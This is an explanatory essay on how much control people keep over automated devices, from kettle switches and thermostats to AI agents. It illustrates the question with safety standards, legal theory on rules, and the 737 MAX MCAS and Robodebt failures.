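# Fixed automation and devices that decide for themselves: where human control should lie

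## What people fix in a kettle, a thermostat and a device that learns

Automation means handing all or part of a task to a device that carries it out without a person directing each step. In fixed automation, the device follows a rule that people wrote in advance, even if it takes its own measurements. An electric kettle, for example, heats water and switches itself off when the water boils. Other devices work out part of the rule for themselves. A thermostat may set its heating timetable from a household's habits. An AI agent, which is software built on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it), chooses its own steps towards a goal that someone has given it. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much people should let devices decide, and for which tasks. The disagreement matters most where a device doses a patient or fires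 a weapon, but it is easier to understand with household devices.

Delegating means letting a device choose the action, within whatever limits people have set. Engineers often use "decide" in a thin sense, to mean only selecting an action based on a measurement. Many household appliances do this all day, but whether any of them decides the way a person does is a separate dispute.

### How a kettle switches itself off

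Older electric kettles could not switch themselves off, and forgotten ones set off smoke detectors and forced hotels to evacuate, according to *How do kettles know when to switch off?* in Ingenia, the magazine of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering. Many modern kettles use a switch based on an invention by the engineer John Crawshaw Taylor. Its working part is a bimetallic disc, made of two bonded layers of metal. One layer expands more than the other as they warm, which bends the disc. Because the disc is dished, it flips suddenly from one curvature to the other at a particular temperature, much as the lid of a new jam jar pops.

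The disc sits outside the water. A channel, typically inside the handle, carries steam to it from the top of the kettle. Before the water boils, little steam reaches the disc, and it stays near room temperature. Once boiling starts, steam quickly heats the disc to nearly 100 °C, the disc snaps, and the current stops.

Shepherd (2003), in *Switch for water boiling appliance such as a kettle*, a European patent application, describes the linkage in a compact version of the switch. A U-shaped slot leaves a tongue in the middle of the disc. When the disc inverts, the tongue pushes a rod through a seal to the dry side of the switch, where the rod tips a sprung lever. The lever has two resting positions, on and off. As it moves to off, a finger on it lifts one electrical contact away from another and breaks the circuit to the heating element. Cool air then flows back over the disc. Some discs return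 to their original shape unaided, typically once they are 30 °C below the temperature at which they snapped, while others need a push from the user. Either way, the lever stays at off until somebody moves the knob, so the kettle cannot switch itself back on.

This linkage computes nothing, but it has a sensor, a threshold and a part that switches the power off without a person reading the measurement first. Measuring therefore does not distinguish fixed automation from devices that seem to choose for themselves.

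An ordinary thermostat in the water would not have worked for Taylor, because it trips at a fixed temperature and the boiling point of water changes with altitude. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and according to Ingenia the boiling point falls by about 0.5 °C for every 150 metres of height, so at 3,000 metres it is roughly 90 °C. A switch set to exactly 100 °C would never trip there, and the kettle would boil dry. On the shore of the Dead Sea, some 430 metres below sea level, the same switch would cut the power a degree or so before the water boiled. Setting it to 90 °C would make the kettle work at 3,000 metres, but at sea level it would switch off ten degrees too early.

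The steam switch also has a constant in it, the temperature at which the disc snaps. But wherever the kettle stands, the temperature at the disc jumps by tens of degrees when the water boils. A disc that snapped at, say, 80 °C would trip both at sea level, where the steam is near 100 °C, and at 3,000 metres, where it is near 90 °C. The designer chose a better thing to measure, so a very simple rule was enough and the kettle didn't need to find out its altitude or revise the rule.

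Some kettles still on sale do not switch themselves off at high altitude. In *Operating the Precision Kettle*, KitchenAid warns owners that at higher altitudes this model will boil until all the water has evaporated unless they turn it off by hand. KitchenAid does not say what the switch senses, though a fixed trip temperature would produce this behaviour. Owners in the mountains therefore have to do a task that the kettle does at sea level, and they learn this only from the instructions. A switch that senses steam can also fail, because with the lid open much of the steam escapes before it reaches the disc, and the kettle may keep boiling.

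A kettle that stops at 100 °C by the sea and at 90 °C in the hills is following the same rule under different conditions, though it can look as if it had adjusted itself. Gamer and Isaksson, two engineers at the industrial company ABB, make a similar point about cars in their opinion piece *autonomous systems*. Anti-lock brakes and stability control have long reacted to changing inputs in real time. They see nothing new in that, and complain that people often misuse the word "autonomous".

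### Five things a person may fix

A kettle's designer makes five choices and could change any one of them without changing the others. The first is the goal, which is boiled water. The second is what to measure, which was the source of the altitude problem. The third is the rule that leads from the measurement to an action. The fourth is the set of limits that the device may not cross, regardless of the rule. The fifth is whether the rule may change while the device is in use, which a kettle's rule may not.

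A kettle shows the difference between a goal and a limit. The patent *Thermally-sensitive controls for electric immersion heaters* describes a control with two heat-sensitive actuators. One responds to steam and ends a normal boil. The other responds to the heating element and cuts the power if it overheats, for example because someone has switched the kettle on without enough water. The inventors mention a nominal temperature of 140 °C for this cut-out, high enough that an element running slightly hot under limescale does not trip it needlessly. They also recommend two sets of contacts that open independently, so that if one set welds shut after long use, the other can still break the circuit. They think this is particularly important for appliances left unattended, such as an automatic early-morning tea maker. Someone had to choose a figure like 140 °C before the kettle was ever used, weighing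 protection against needless cut-outs.

### Feedback, adaptation and learning

A kitchen timer measures only time, so if it controls a heater, the heater runs for the set hour whether the room is freezing or stifling. A room thermostat uses feedback, which means it measures the result of its last action and corrects the next one. A Caltech textbook on feedback defines the term more generally, as an interaction between two or more systems in which each influences the other. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. In this case, the heater changes the room's temperature, which then determines when the heater runs.

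The person's part in this loop is the set point, the value that the controller should reach or hold. A control textbook from Pearson illustrates it with a house on a morning when the outside temperature is 50 °F (10 °C). The thermostat starts at 55 °F. At 6 a.m. the setting goes up to 65 °F (about 18 °C), the furnace brings the house to that level, and from then on the temperature cycles around it as the furnace goes on and off. Written out, with *r* for the set point, *y* for the measured temperature and *δ* for a small margin, the rule is:

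- heater on when *y* falls to *r* − *δ*;
- heater off when *y* rises to *r* + *δ*;
- otherwise, no change.

The margin prevents the heater from switching on and off every few seconds. The thermostat works without any information about why the room has cooled. A lecture at the University of Illinois lists opening doors, the weather outside and the number of people in the house among the disturbances a thermostat handles, and the three lines above cover all of them. The kettle also has a feedback loop, but it closes only once per boil.

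The maker of a thermostat fixes the rule and the margin. The householder fixes the target temperature, *r*, and can change it as often as he or she likes without changing the rule.

An adaptive controller goes a step further by changing its rule for turning measurements into actions while it is in use. Many controllers act in proportion to the error, so that the heating power is *K* × (*r* − *y*), where *K* is a number called the gain. A large *K* suits a draughty house, but in a well-insulated one it may send the temperature past the set point, so that the room swings between too warm and too cold. In fixed automation, an engineer chooses *K* and it stays the same. An adaptive controller has a second, slower loop that examines how the room has responded over hours or days and adjusts *K*. If builders insulate the house, the controller will eventually produce a different heating power for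 the same measurement and set point.

People wrote the procedure for altering *K*, and that procedure does not change, so mathematically the whole arrangement is fixed automation with a longer memory. The distinction is still worth keeping because an adaptive controller is harder to test. Hager, Rus and colleagues (2015) observe in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* that where people have fixed the rules in advance, they can in most cases test a system against all inputs, or at least a representative set, and so guarantee the output. The maker of an adaptive controller would also have to test it against possible histories, and the histories of a million houses are much harder to sample than the temperatures in one house.

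Some devices learn only before they are released. To build a camera that sorts fruit on a conveyor belt, for example, developers show a program many thousands of pictures of sound and bruised apples, and the program derives a rule for telling them apart. The developers then lock every number in that rule and release the system. This learned but frozen system responds to the same input in the same way every time, as a kettle does, and its makers can test the exact rule that will be in use. But no person wrote that rule, and the makers may be unable to explain why a particular apple went into the wrong bin. The rule changes only when they release a new version, not through use.

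The table applies the five headings to six devices. The entries for the pump and the agent describe common designs, and individual products vary.

| Device | Goal | What it measures | Rule from measurement to action | Limits | May the rule change in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | User sets a number of minutes | Elapsed time, nothing about the result | Maker's: switch off at zero | Longest setting on the dial | No |
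| Kettle | Maker's: boiled water; the user only starts it | Heat of the steam at the switch | Maker's: disc snaps, current stops | Separate cut-out if the element overheats | No |
| Room thermostat | User chooses the set point | Room temperature | Maker's: on below the set point, off above it | Lowest and highest settings | No |
| Thermostat that learns habits | User's comfort; the device works out many of the set points | Room temperature, time of day, each turn of the dial | Maker's for switching the heat; the device's own for the timetable | Lowest and highest temperatures | Yes, the timetable |
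| Insulin pump that sets its own doses | A target level of blood sugar, from a range the maker allows | Sugar level, through a sensor under the skin | Maker's dosing formula, with settings for the individual patient | Largest permitted dose; a stop when sugar runs low | In some models |
| AI agent | User states a task in words; the agent picks the intermediate goals | Whatever it looks up, including the results of its own steps | Learned from data before release | Permissions, spending caps and approvals, if anyone has set them | Usually frozen, but its notes and earlier results alter what it does next |

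At its lowest layer, a learning thermostat follows the same fixed rule as one from the 1950s, turning the heat on below the set point and off above it. The householder used to choose the set point each time, but the device now infers it from earlier choices. Someone who wants to know how much control has passed to the device will therefore learn more by asking who or what chose 18 °C for this morning than by examining the wiring.

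The agent's entry in the last column is the difficult one. Its language model is usually frozen, so by the test just given the agent belongs with the fruit sorter. But an agent reads its own earlier output and often keeps notes between tasks, so two identical requests a week apart may lead to quite different sequences of steps. It is arguably a frozen rule that behaves in use like an adaptive system.

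A designer can also mix the entries within one machine. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compares a thermostat with a driverless train shuttle, a chess robot, a football-playing robot and a self-driving car. In the shuttle, an explicit controller, worked out in advance, usually handles safety, while a computer calculates other commands during the journey to suit the passenger load and comfort. Sifakis also lists five functions: perceiving, building an up-to-date model of the surroundings, choosing among goals, planning, and self-adaptation. A machine becomes more autonomous as it takes over each of these from a person. He does not list limits separately, because he counts conditions that a system must never violate among its goals. Listing them separately seems preferable here, because some people would hand over nearly everything else but keep control of the limits.

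### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers more often sort devices into automatic, automated and autonomous, a usage that Scharre and Horowitz (2015) record in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Automatic devices, such as toasters, mechanical thermostats, trip wires and mines, give simple mechanical responses to their surroundings. Automated devices, such as programmable thermostats and self-driving cars, follow more complex rules. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct or teach themselves, or whose behaviour nobody could predict directly by inspecting the code. Examples include a robot that taught itself to walk and the Nest, a thermostat that learns its owner's habits. HIIG's *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay from a Berlin internet research institute, has much the same sequence: a simple threshold, then a detailed recipe that humans wrote,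 then patterns that the system has drawn from data.

A kettle is automatic under both Hager and colleagues' definition and Scharre and Horowitz's, but the two papers disagree about more complex machines. Hager and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can reach a goal while obeying constraints, in situations for which nobody could write explicit rules beforehand. Their first example is a car that takes its passenger to a destination within the traffic laws. Scharre and Horowitz had earlier classed self-driving cars as merely automated. The papers came out within five months of each other, so technical progress does not explain the difference. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the categories have no clear boundaries, and CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank that published their paper, repeated the concession that April.

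Official definitions differ even more. bidt's *autonomous systems*, a page from a Bavarian institute for research on digital change, quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which reserves the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. A car that goes only where its passenger asks would not qualify. A UK government policy paper puts systems that make independent decisions within human-defined goals at the top of its scale, so a system with the highest British grade may not count as autonomous under the international standard. In a draft vocabulary for new forms of aviation, BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines autonomy by how much oversight and control people exercise. By that measure, an unattended toaster is arguably more autonomous than an AI agent that needs a person's approval for every step.

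Such differences matter when a government makes promises in these terms. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, Enemark compared a broad definition of autonomous weapons, which includes some existing systems, with a stricter British one, which requires a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". He presumed that the Ministry of Defence was using the strict definition when it gave its assurance that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Such an assurance restricts little if the definition covers only machines that do not yet exist. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts endorsed the criticism that the phrase sets a technical bar that may be unattainable and departs from the definitions of many other states. The ministry has since withdrawn the doctrine that contained the phrase.

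The word "autonomy" is confusing partly because it covers several questions. Scharre and Horowitz separate three: how complex the machine is, whether a person can intervene while it runs, and which task it performs. A toaster and a landmine are about equally simple, and nobody supervises either once it is active. They differ only in their task, which is why the landmine is far more dangerous.

### Five views of what to fix

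The main positions differ largely over which items in the table people should fix. On the most cautious view, people should write the rule and the device should only follow it, as with the kettle. Others hold that the device should decide wherever it decides better than people do, and they can cite evidence such as a trial of insulin pumps. On an intermediate view, people should set the limits and let the device choose its actions within them. A fourth view is that some decisions, such as whether to kill someone, belong to people however capable the device becomes, because the objection is to handing them over at all. On the fifth view, a device is under human control if it responds to the reasons that matter to the people concerned and its acts can be traced to a person who understands the device, even if no person wrote the rule.

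## The view that people should write the rule and the device should only follow it

The most cautious view is that a device should only follow rules that people have written, as a kettle does. Its supporters value written rules because anyone with the right training can read them before a device follows them, and engineers can test them against the inputs they foresee. An authority can also publish the rules, and someone harmed by a rule can contest it and find out who wrote it. Supporters need not believe that people choose better than machines in any particular case.

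Much of this case predates computers and comes from writers on the rule of law. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), wanted governments "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people could foresee what officials would do and plan their lives around it. Even a rule that is not especially wise can provide this benefit. For example, it matters little whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone knows which.

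In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller told the story of a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides case by case without general rules, keeps his code secret, and makes laws that apply to the past. He writes rules that nobody can understand, that contradict one another, or that demand the impossible. He changes them too often, and when he finally has a decent code, his decisions in court bear no relation to it. Fuller derived a requirement that law has to meet from each failure.

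Hayek and Fuller were writing about officials who govern people, but pilots, patients and benefit claimants also have to plan around what a device will do. Fixed automation meets Fuller's last requirement, that officials act according to the declared rules, better than any official can, because a device such as a bimetallic disc cannot make exceptions. An adaptive system has difficulty meeting his requirement that rules stay constant, because its rule changes as it learns. A system that stops learning before it is used meets that requirement, but it may fail his requirement that people can understand the rule.

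### Trips in process plants

Engineers who protect chemical plants, railways and heavy machinery have followed something close to this view for decades. Their field is functional safety, which *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines as the safety achieved by active electrical and electronic systems that respond to hazardous situations. The classic example is a trip, which shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Slides for an International Society of Automation event (ISA, 2024) show a larger version of the kettle's arrangement, in which a pressure vessel has a pressure sensor, a controller labelled "If.. do" and a shutdown valve.

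The general standard for such systems is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. It requires engineers to analyse the hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. They must then show that the hardware tolerates faults, the software does what they specified, and the whole function is reliable enough for its level.

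Lundteigen follows one requirement through this process: "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure." The next document names the controller that will run the logic. A more detailed one names the pressure transmitter, the card and channel that receive its signal, and the valve that the output operates. If the valve later fails to close, an investigator can trace the failure back to that sentence and the people who approved it. Engineers keep the programs simple for the same reason. For example, programmers may not use loops in safety applications written for one ABB controller in a language called structured text. Engineers may have to revisit the hazard assessment even to change a set point.

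Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit artificial intelligence, and suggests several reasons. A trained system's specification is implicit in its training data, so nobody can check the software against an explicit one. Reviewers cannot read the code for design faults as they would with conventional code, and the system is not transparent enough to verify fully. It may also behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete or its performance declines.

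The ban may not be absolute. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The entry is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it may not have been meant to cover every use of a trained model. In practice this makes little difference, because an engineer who wanted to use a trained model in a high-integrity trip would still have to justify going against the standard's advice.

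Later work by the international standards bodies has opened the door further. They set it out in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its authors note that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI, and they offer a classification as an example of how engineers might proceed. It has three classes:

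- Class I covers AI technology that engineers can develop and review under the existing safety standards.
- Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but for which engineers can identify extra requirements and tests that close the gap.
- Class III covers technology for which nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

The paper combines these classes with how close the AI is to the safety function. An AI that is part of that function, helps engineers develop it, or can affect it indirectly may learn only during development. Because further learning would undermine the earlier tests, the paper allows learning in use only where the AI is so well separated from the safety function that it cannot affect it.

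The next edition of IEC 61508 looks likely to include this. In the draft BSI has released for comment, the standard applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms if they also meet the requirements of a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The new edition is expected in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British industry group. The companion specification is also unfinished. The comment period on a draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed only in April 2026.

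The engineers who have come closest to practising the cautious view are therefore preparing to give up one part of it. They would accept some rules that no person wrote, provided that the rules stay frozen and pass extra tests. They have made a similar concession before. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers preferred hardwired relays, whose behaviour they could see and check, and worried that software faults might stay hidden for years. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer those worries. What counts as a readable rule has thus changed once already, but the change required better methods of checking software.

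### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Even someone who likes written rules has to ask when they are worth the trouble. The standard analysis is by the legal economist Louis Kaplow. A rule, as Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, uses the word, is a law whose content officials settle before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard is a law whose content a court or official settles afterwards, such as a duty not to drive at an excessive speed. (This has nothing to do with technical standards like IEC 61508.)

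Kaplow compares the two by looking at who has to find things out, and when:

1. The lawmaker pays more for a rule, because someone must study the problem and settle the details in advance. A standard leaves most of that work for later.
2. People who want to obey the law pay more under a standard. They have to predict what a court will decide, or hire a lawyer to predict it, whereas they can look up a rule. More of them will therefore learn what a rule requires and act on it.
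3. Officials who apply the law pay more under a standard, because they have to work out its content for the case in front of them.

The lawmaker writes the rule once, while the other work recurs with every case. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and varies little, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

For example, suppose a town has to decide who gets a parking permit. It could spend £10,000 working out a precise rule based on distance from the station, then £5 checking each application. Or it could spend £1,000 on a standard of "reasonable need", then £50 weighing each application.

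| Applications | Total cost with the rule | Total cost with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | £10,250 | £3,500 |
| 200 | £11,000 | £11,000 |
| 5,000 | £35,000 | £251,000 |

The rule costs £9,000 more to write than the standard and saves £45 on each application, so it pays for itself after 9,000 ÷ 45 = 200 applications. In general, if *W* is the cost of writing and *a* is the cost of each application, the rule is cheaper once the number of applications exceeds (*W*<sub>rule</sub> − *W*<sub>standard</sub>) ÷ (*a*<sub>standard</sub> − *a*<sub>rule</sub>).

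This assumes that the rule gives the right answer every time. Now suppose that 2% of applicants are people whom the rule's authors did not think of, such as a carer who lives outside the zone but spends every night with a patient inside it, and that each wrong refusal does £1,000 of harm. That adds an average of £20 per application, so the rule breaks even at 360 applications instead of 200. If such people make up 5% of applicants, the average harm is £50, the rule costs £55 per case against £50 for the standard, and it never pays, however many people apply. (The sums generously assume that officials applying the standard make no mistakes.)

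Kaplow separates the question of when officials settle the law's content from that of how many distinctions the law draws, though people often confuse the two. He also separates them in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). A rule can be detailed, and a court can apply a standard crudely. Critics who blame rules as such for catching too much or too little are often comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. The town could add an exception for carers, but it would first have to realise that they needed one.

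Even if using a machine to apply the rule made checking an application free, the town's original break-even point would fall only from 200 to 180. The larger effect is on volume, because a machine can process far more cases than a staff of clerks. If the rule contains a mistake, the machine repeats it in every case of that type.

### Vehicles in the park

The main objection to the cautious view is that nobody can write a rule for every case. The best-known version comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who presented it in a 1958 article in the *Harvard Law Review* and developed it in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The rule clearly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Words have a core of settled meaning and what Hart called a penumbra, where a competent speaker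 could either apply the word or not. He called this feature of rules their open texture, a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

Better drafting would not remove the problem, which Hart traced to two human limitations. Rule-makers don't know all the combinations of facts the future will bring and, partly for that reason, their aim is less definite than it seems. The people who banned vehicles wanted peace in the park and had cars in mind. They had not considered whether to give up some of that peace so that children could enjoy toy cars. Until such a case arises, they have no settled intention about it for a better drafter to write down.

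Fuller replied that a rule's wording may not settle even a core case. Suppose veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban was meant to cover it. For Fuller, someone has to ask what the rule is for even when its wording is clear.

Hart's problem also appears in the ISO/IEC report. Its example is the goal of detecting all pedestrians on a road, where it is unclear how anyone could define every possible case, such as a person in a wheelchair. The report notes that some existing standards avoid the difficulty by replacing the idea of a person with a quantity, such as a certain number of pixels or samples that must return a value within a stated tolerance.

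Most fixed automation works this way, with people writing the rule and the device following it. A court deciding whether a ban on vehicles covers roller skates can consider what the ban was for. A device that compares a number with a threshold has no such doubtful cases, since the number is either above the threshold or below it. The problem is instead that the number may no longer represent what people cared about, and the device will keep acting on it in the same way.

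Supporters of the cautious view can answer Hart partly with his own argument. If the features of the world were finite and known in advance, he wrote, people could make a rule for every possibility, and it would be "a world fit for 'mechanical' jurisprudence". Our world isn't like that, but parts of it come close, such as the inside of a kettle or a pressure vessel with a well-understood reaction. Supporters can say that fixed rules belong in places like these, and that engineers should not automate a task unless they can limit it to possibilities known in advance. Two well-documented disasters show what happens when people misjudge how far a task is limited in this way. Neither system involved learning, and probably neither would count as AI under the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems that run solely on rules written by people.

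### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. In some manoeuvres this made the nose tend to rise too easily. To compensate, Boeing added a piece of software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It relied on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. The rule was roughly this:

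- if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the measured angle is above a threshold, turn the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds;
- stop if the pilot uses the electric trim switches;
- if the measured angle is still too high five seconds later, do it again.

The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up, until the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left-hand sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees while the right-hand one showed about 15. MCAS pushed the nose down in response to the left-hand reading, and all 157 people on board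 died in the crash. American and Ethiopian investigators agree on how MCAS responded but still disagree about what broke the sensor.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on a single sensor, the lack of guidance on MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and Boeing's assumptions about how crews would react. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and deal with a false activation within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Boeing had placed a false activation in normal flight in a hazard category for which a single sensor was acceptable, partly because it expected pilots to react quickly.

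Boeing had also changed the rule during development. An early version could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees and needed a second measurement, of the force on the aircraft, before it acted. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for flight at lower speeds and dropped the second measurement. Key certification engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the revision. In a process plant, changing a number like that may reopen the whole hazard assessment.

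MCAS is thus weak evidence against fixed rules done well. The rule was simple enough to write in three lines, and anyone who reads them knowing that the system relied on one sensor can see the danger. But the case counts against the idea that people can understand the human-written rules they depend on. Pilots could not plan around a rule that nobody had told them about, much like the subjects of Fuller's king when he kept his code secret.

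The remedy was another fixed rule. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

### Robodebt's division by 26

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. When these figures did not match what a claimant had reported, the government asked the claimant to explain. If the claimant did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly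 across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose, for example, that a woman is out of work for the first half of the year and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. Averaging that over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, she will appear to have been overpaid A$450 a fortnight, and she will receive a demand for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

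Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never varies. But many people on benefits were moving in and out of work or doing casual shifts, so the method was applied to the people it suited least. Officials had used averaging in some cases before, but they had usually sought evidence from employers too, and they had handled about 20,000 cases a year. The automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week. The task was frequent enough to be ideal for a rule by Kaplow's criterion, but the cases were not alike.

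When the Federal Court approved the settlement of the Robodebt class action in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected roughly A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. He called the scheme a massive failure of public administration. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard evidence from families who had lost relatives to suicide.

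Robodebt is harder for defenders of the cautious view to explain away than MCAS, because no sensor failed and the software did exactly what its designers intended. Their best point is that the scheme broke another of Fuller's requirements, since officials were not applying the law that Parliament had passed. That law based debts on actual fortnightly income. The rule written into the software contradicted it, yet the scheme still sent out letters based on the software's rule.

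### How long the faults took to come out

Supporters of written rules reply that in both cases people could find the fault and identify who was responsible. An investigator could read what MCAS did when its sensor failed, and a claimant could reproduce the amount of a Robodebt demand with a calculator. The dates only partly support this reply.

| | MCAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inside raises the weakness | 2015: a Boeing engineer asks whether the design is vulnerable to a single faulty sensor | Late 2014: government lawyers advise that debts based on averaging may not fit the law |
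| The harm begins | October 2018: Lion Air crash | Mid-2015: first debts |
| People outside learn of the problem | November 2018: Boeing tells airlines that MCAS exists | By early 2017: claimants, journalists and a tribunal member object |
| The government or company acknowledges it | April 2019: Boeing's chief executive accepts that false readings set off MCAS in both crashes | November 2019: the government concedes a test case in the Federal Court |
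| The rule stops operating | March 2019: regulators ground the aircraft | November 2019: the government stops raising debts from averaging alone |

In each case somebody had noticed the weakness before the rule hurt anyone, which supports the claim that people can inspect written rules. But acknowledgement of the weakness came more than five months after the first MCAS crash and more than four years after the first Robodebt demands. Neither delay happened because the rule was hard to read. Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing warned airlines that a false reading could push the nose down, but it did not name MCAS. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

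The Royal Commission into Robodebt found that the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging or any need to change the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The government did not appeal, and it kept using the method for another two and a half years. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not cite them.

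A written rule therefore shortens the technical part of an inquiry, which might have taken much longer if investigators had had to work out what a trained model was responding to. But the organisation that owns the rule can still refuse to admit that it is wrong. Assigning the fault to particular people was harder still. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than US$2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, but in 2022 a jury acquitted the only individual prosecutors put on trial, a former chief technical pilot. The Robodebt commissioner criticised ministers and senior officials by name, but put her referrals of individuals for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter.

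## The view that the device should decide wherever it decides better

The second view judges a decision by what happens to the people it affects. Its supporters would let a device dose a patient if it did so more accurately than the patient or a doctor could, even if no person wrote the rule it follows. People have to write a rule before the case arises, whereas a device measures the case itself, sometimes every few minutes, and can use facts that no author of a rule had. Supporters would therefore use experiments to determine who or what should decide, and the answer may differ from task to task. This approach depends on choosing the right goal, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a goal people have stated wrongly.

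### Simon's two kinds of decision

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave an early version of the argument in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He placed decisions on a scale. Programmed decisions, such as pricing an ordinary order or restocking office supplies, are at one end. They recur so often that an organisation has a definite procedure for them, which need not involve a computer. Nonprogrammed decisions, at the other end, are new, poorly structured or unusually important, so no ready procedure fits them. One of his examples was General Eisenhower's decision to go ahead on D-Day.

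Simon expected machines to take over both programmed and nonprogrammed decisions, whereas the cautious view would give them only the programmed ones. For nonprogrammed decisions he relied on heuristic programs, which look for a solution using rules of thumb instead of working through every possibility. In the 1950s he had helped to write one, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic, and he thought that people solved unfamiliar problems in much the same way. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, but in 1985 people still made most nonprogrammed decisions.

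Simon's critics doubted that a procedure could capture an expert's intuition. In *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977), one of these critics, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, began to question Simon's account of intuition. If intuition does contain something that procedures leave out, experts should do better than procedures when both judge the same cases. Psychologists had been comparing the two since well before Simon's book.

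### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, collected the early results in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He distinguished two ways of combining information already gathered about a person. In clinical prediction, a professional judges from the information. In mechanical prediction, a formula or table gives the answer, and anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same result. Meehl found roughly twenty studies that compared the two, on outcomes such as success in training, reoffending, and recovery from serious mental illness. In all but one, the mechanical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

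In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues repeated the exercise with 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical prediction in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The clinicians' experience made no clear difference, and they did worse relative to the mechanical predictions when the information included an interview.

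In one of the best-known comparisons, a simple formula did better than clinicians. In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and asked 29 clinicians to judge from the profile alone whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. He then tried many formulas. A good one added the scores on three of the test's scales and subtracted the scores on two others, and a result of 45 or more indicated psychosis. The formula matched the patients' actual diagnoses in 70% of cases. The clinicians averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

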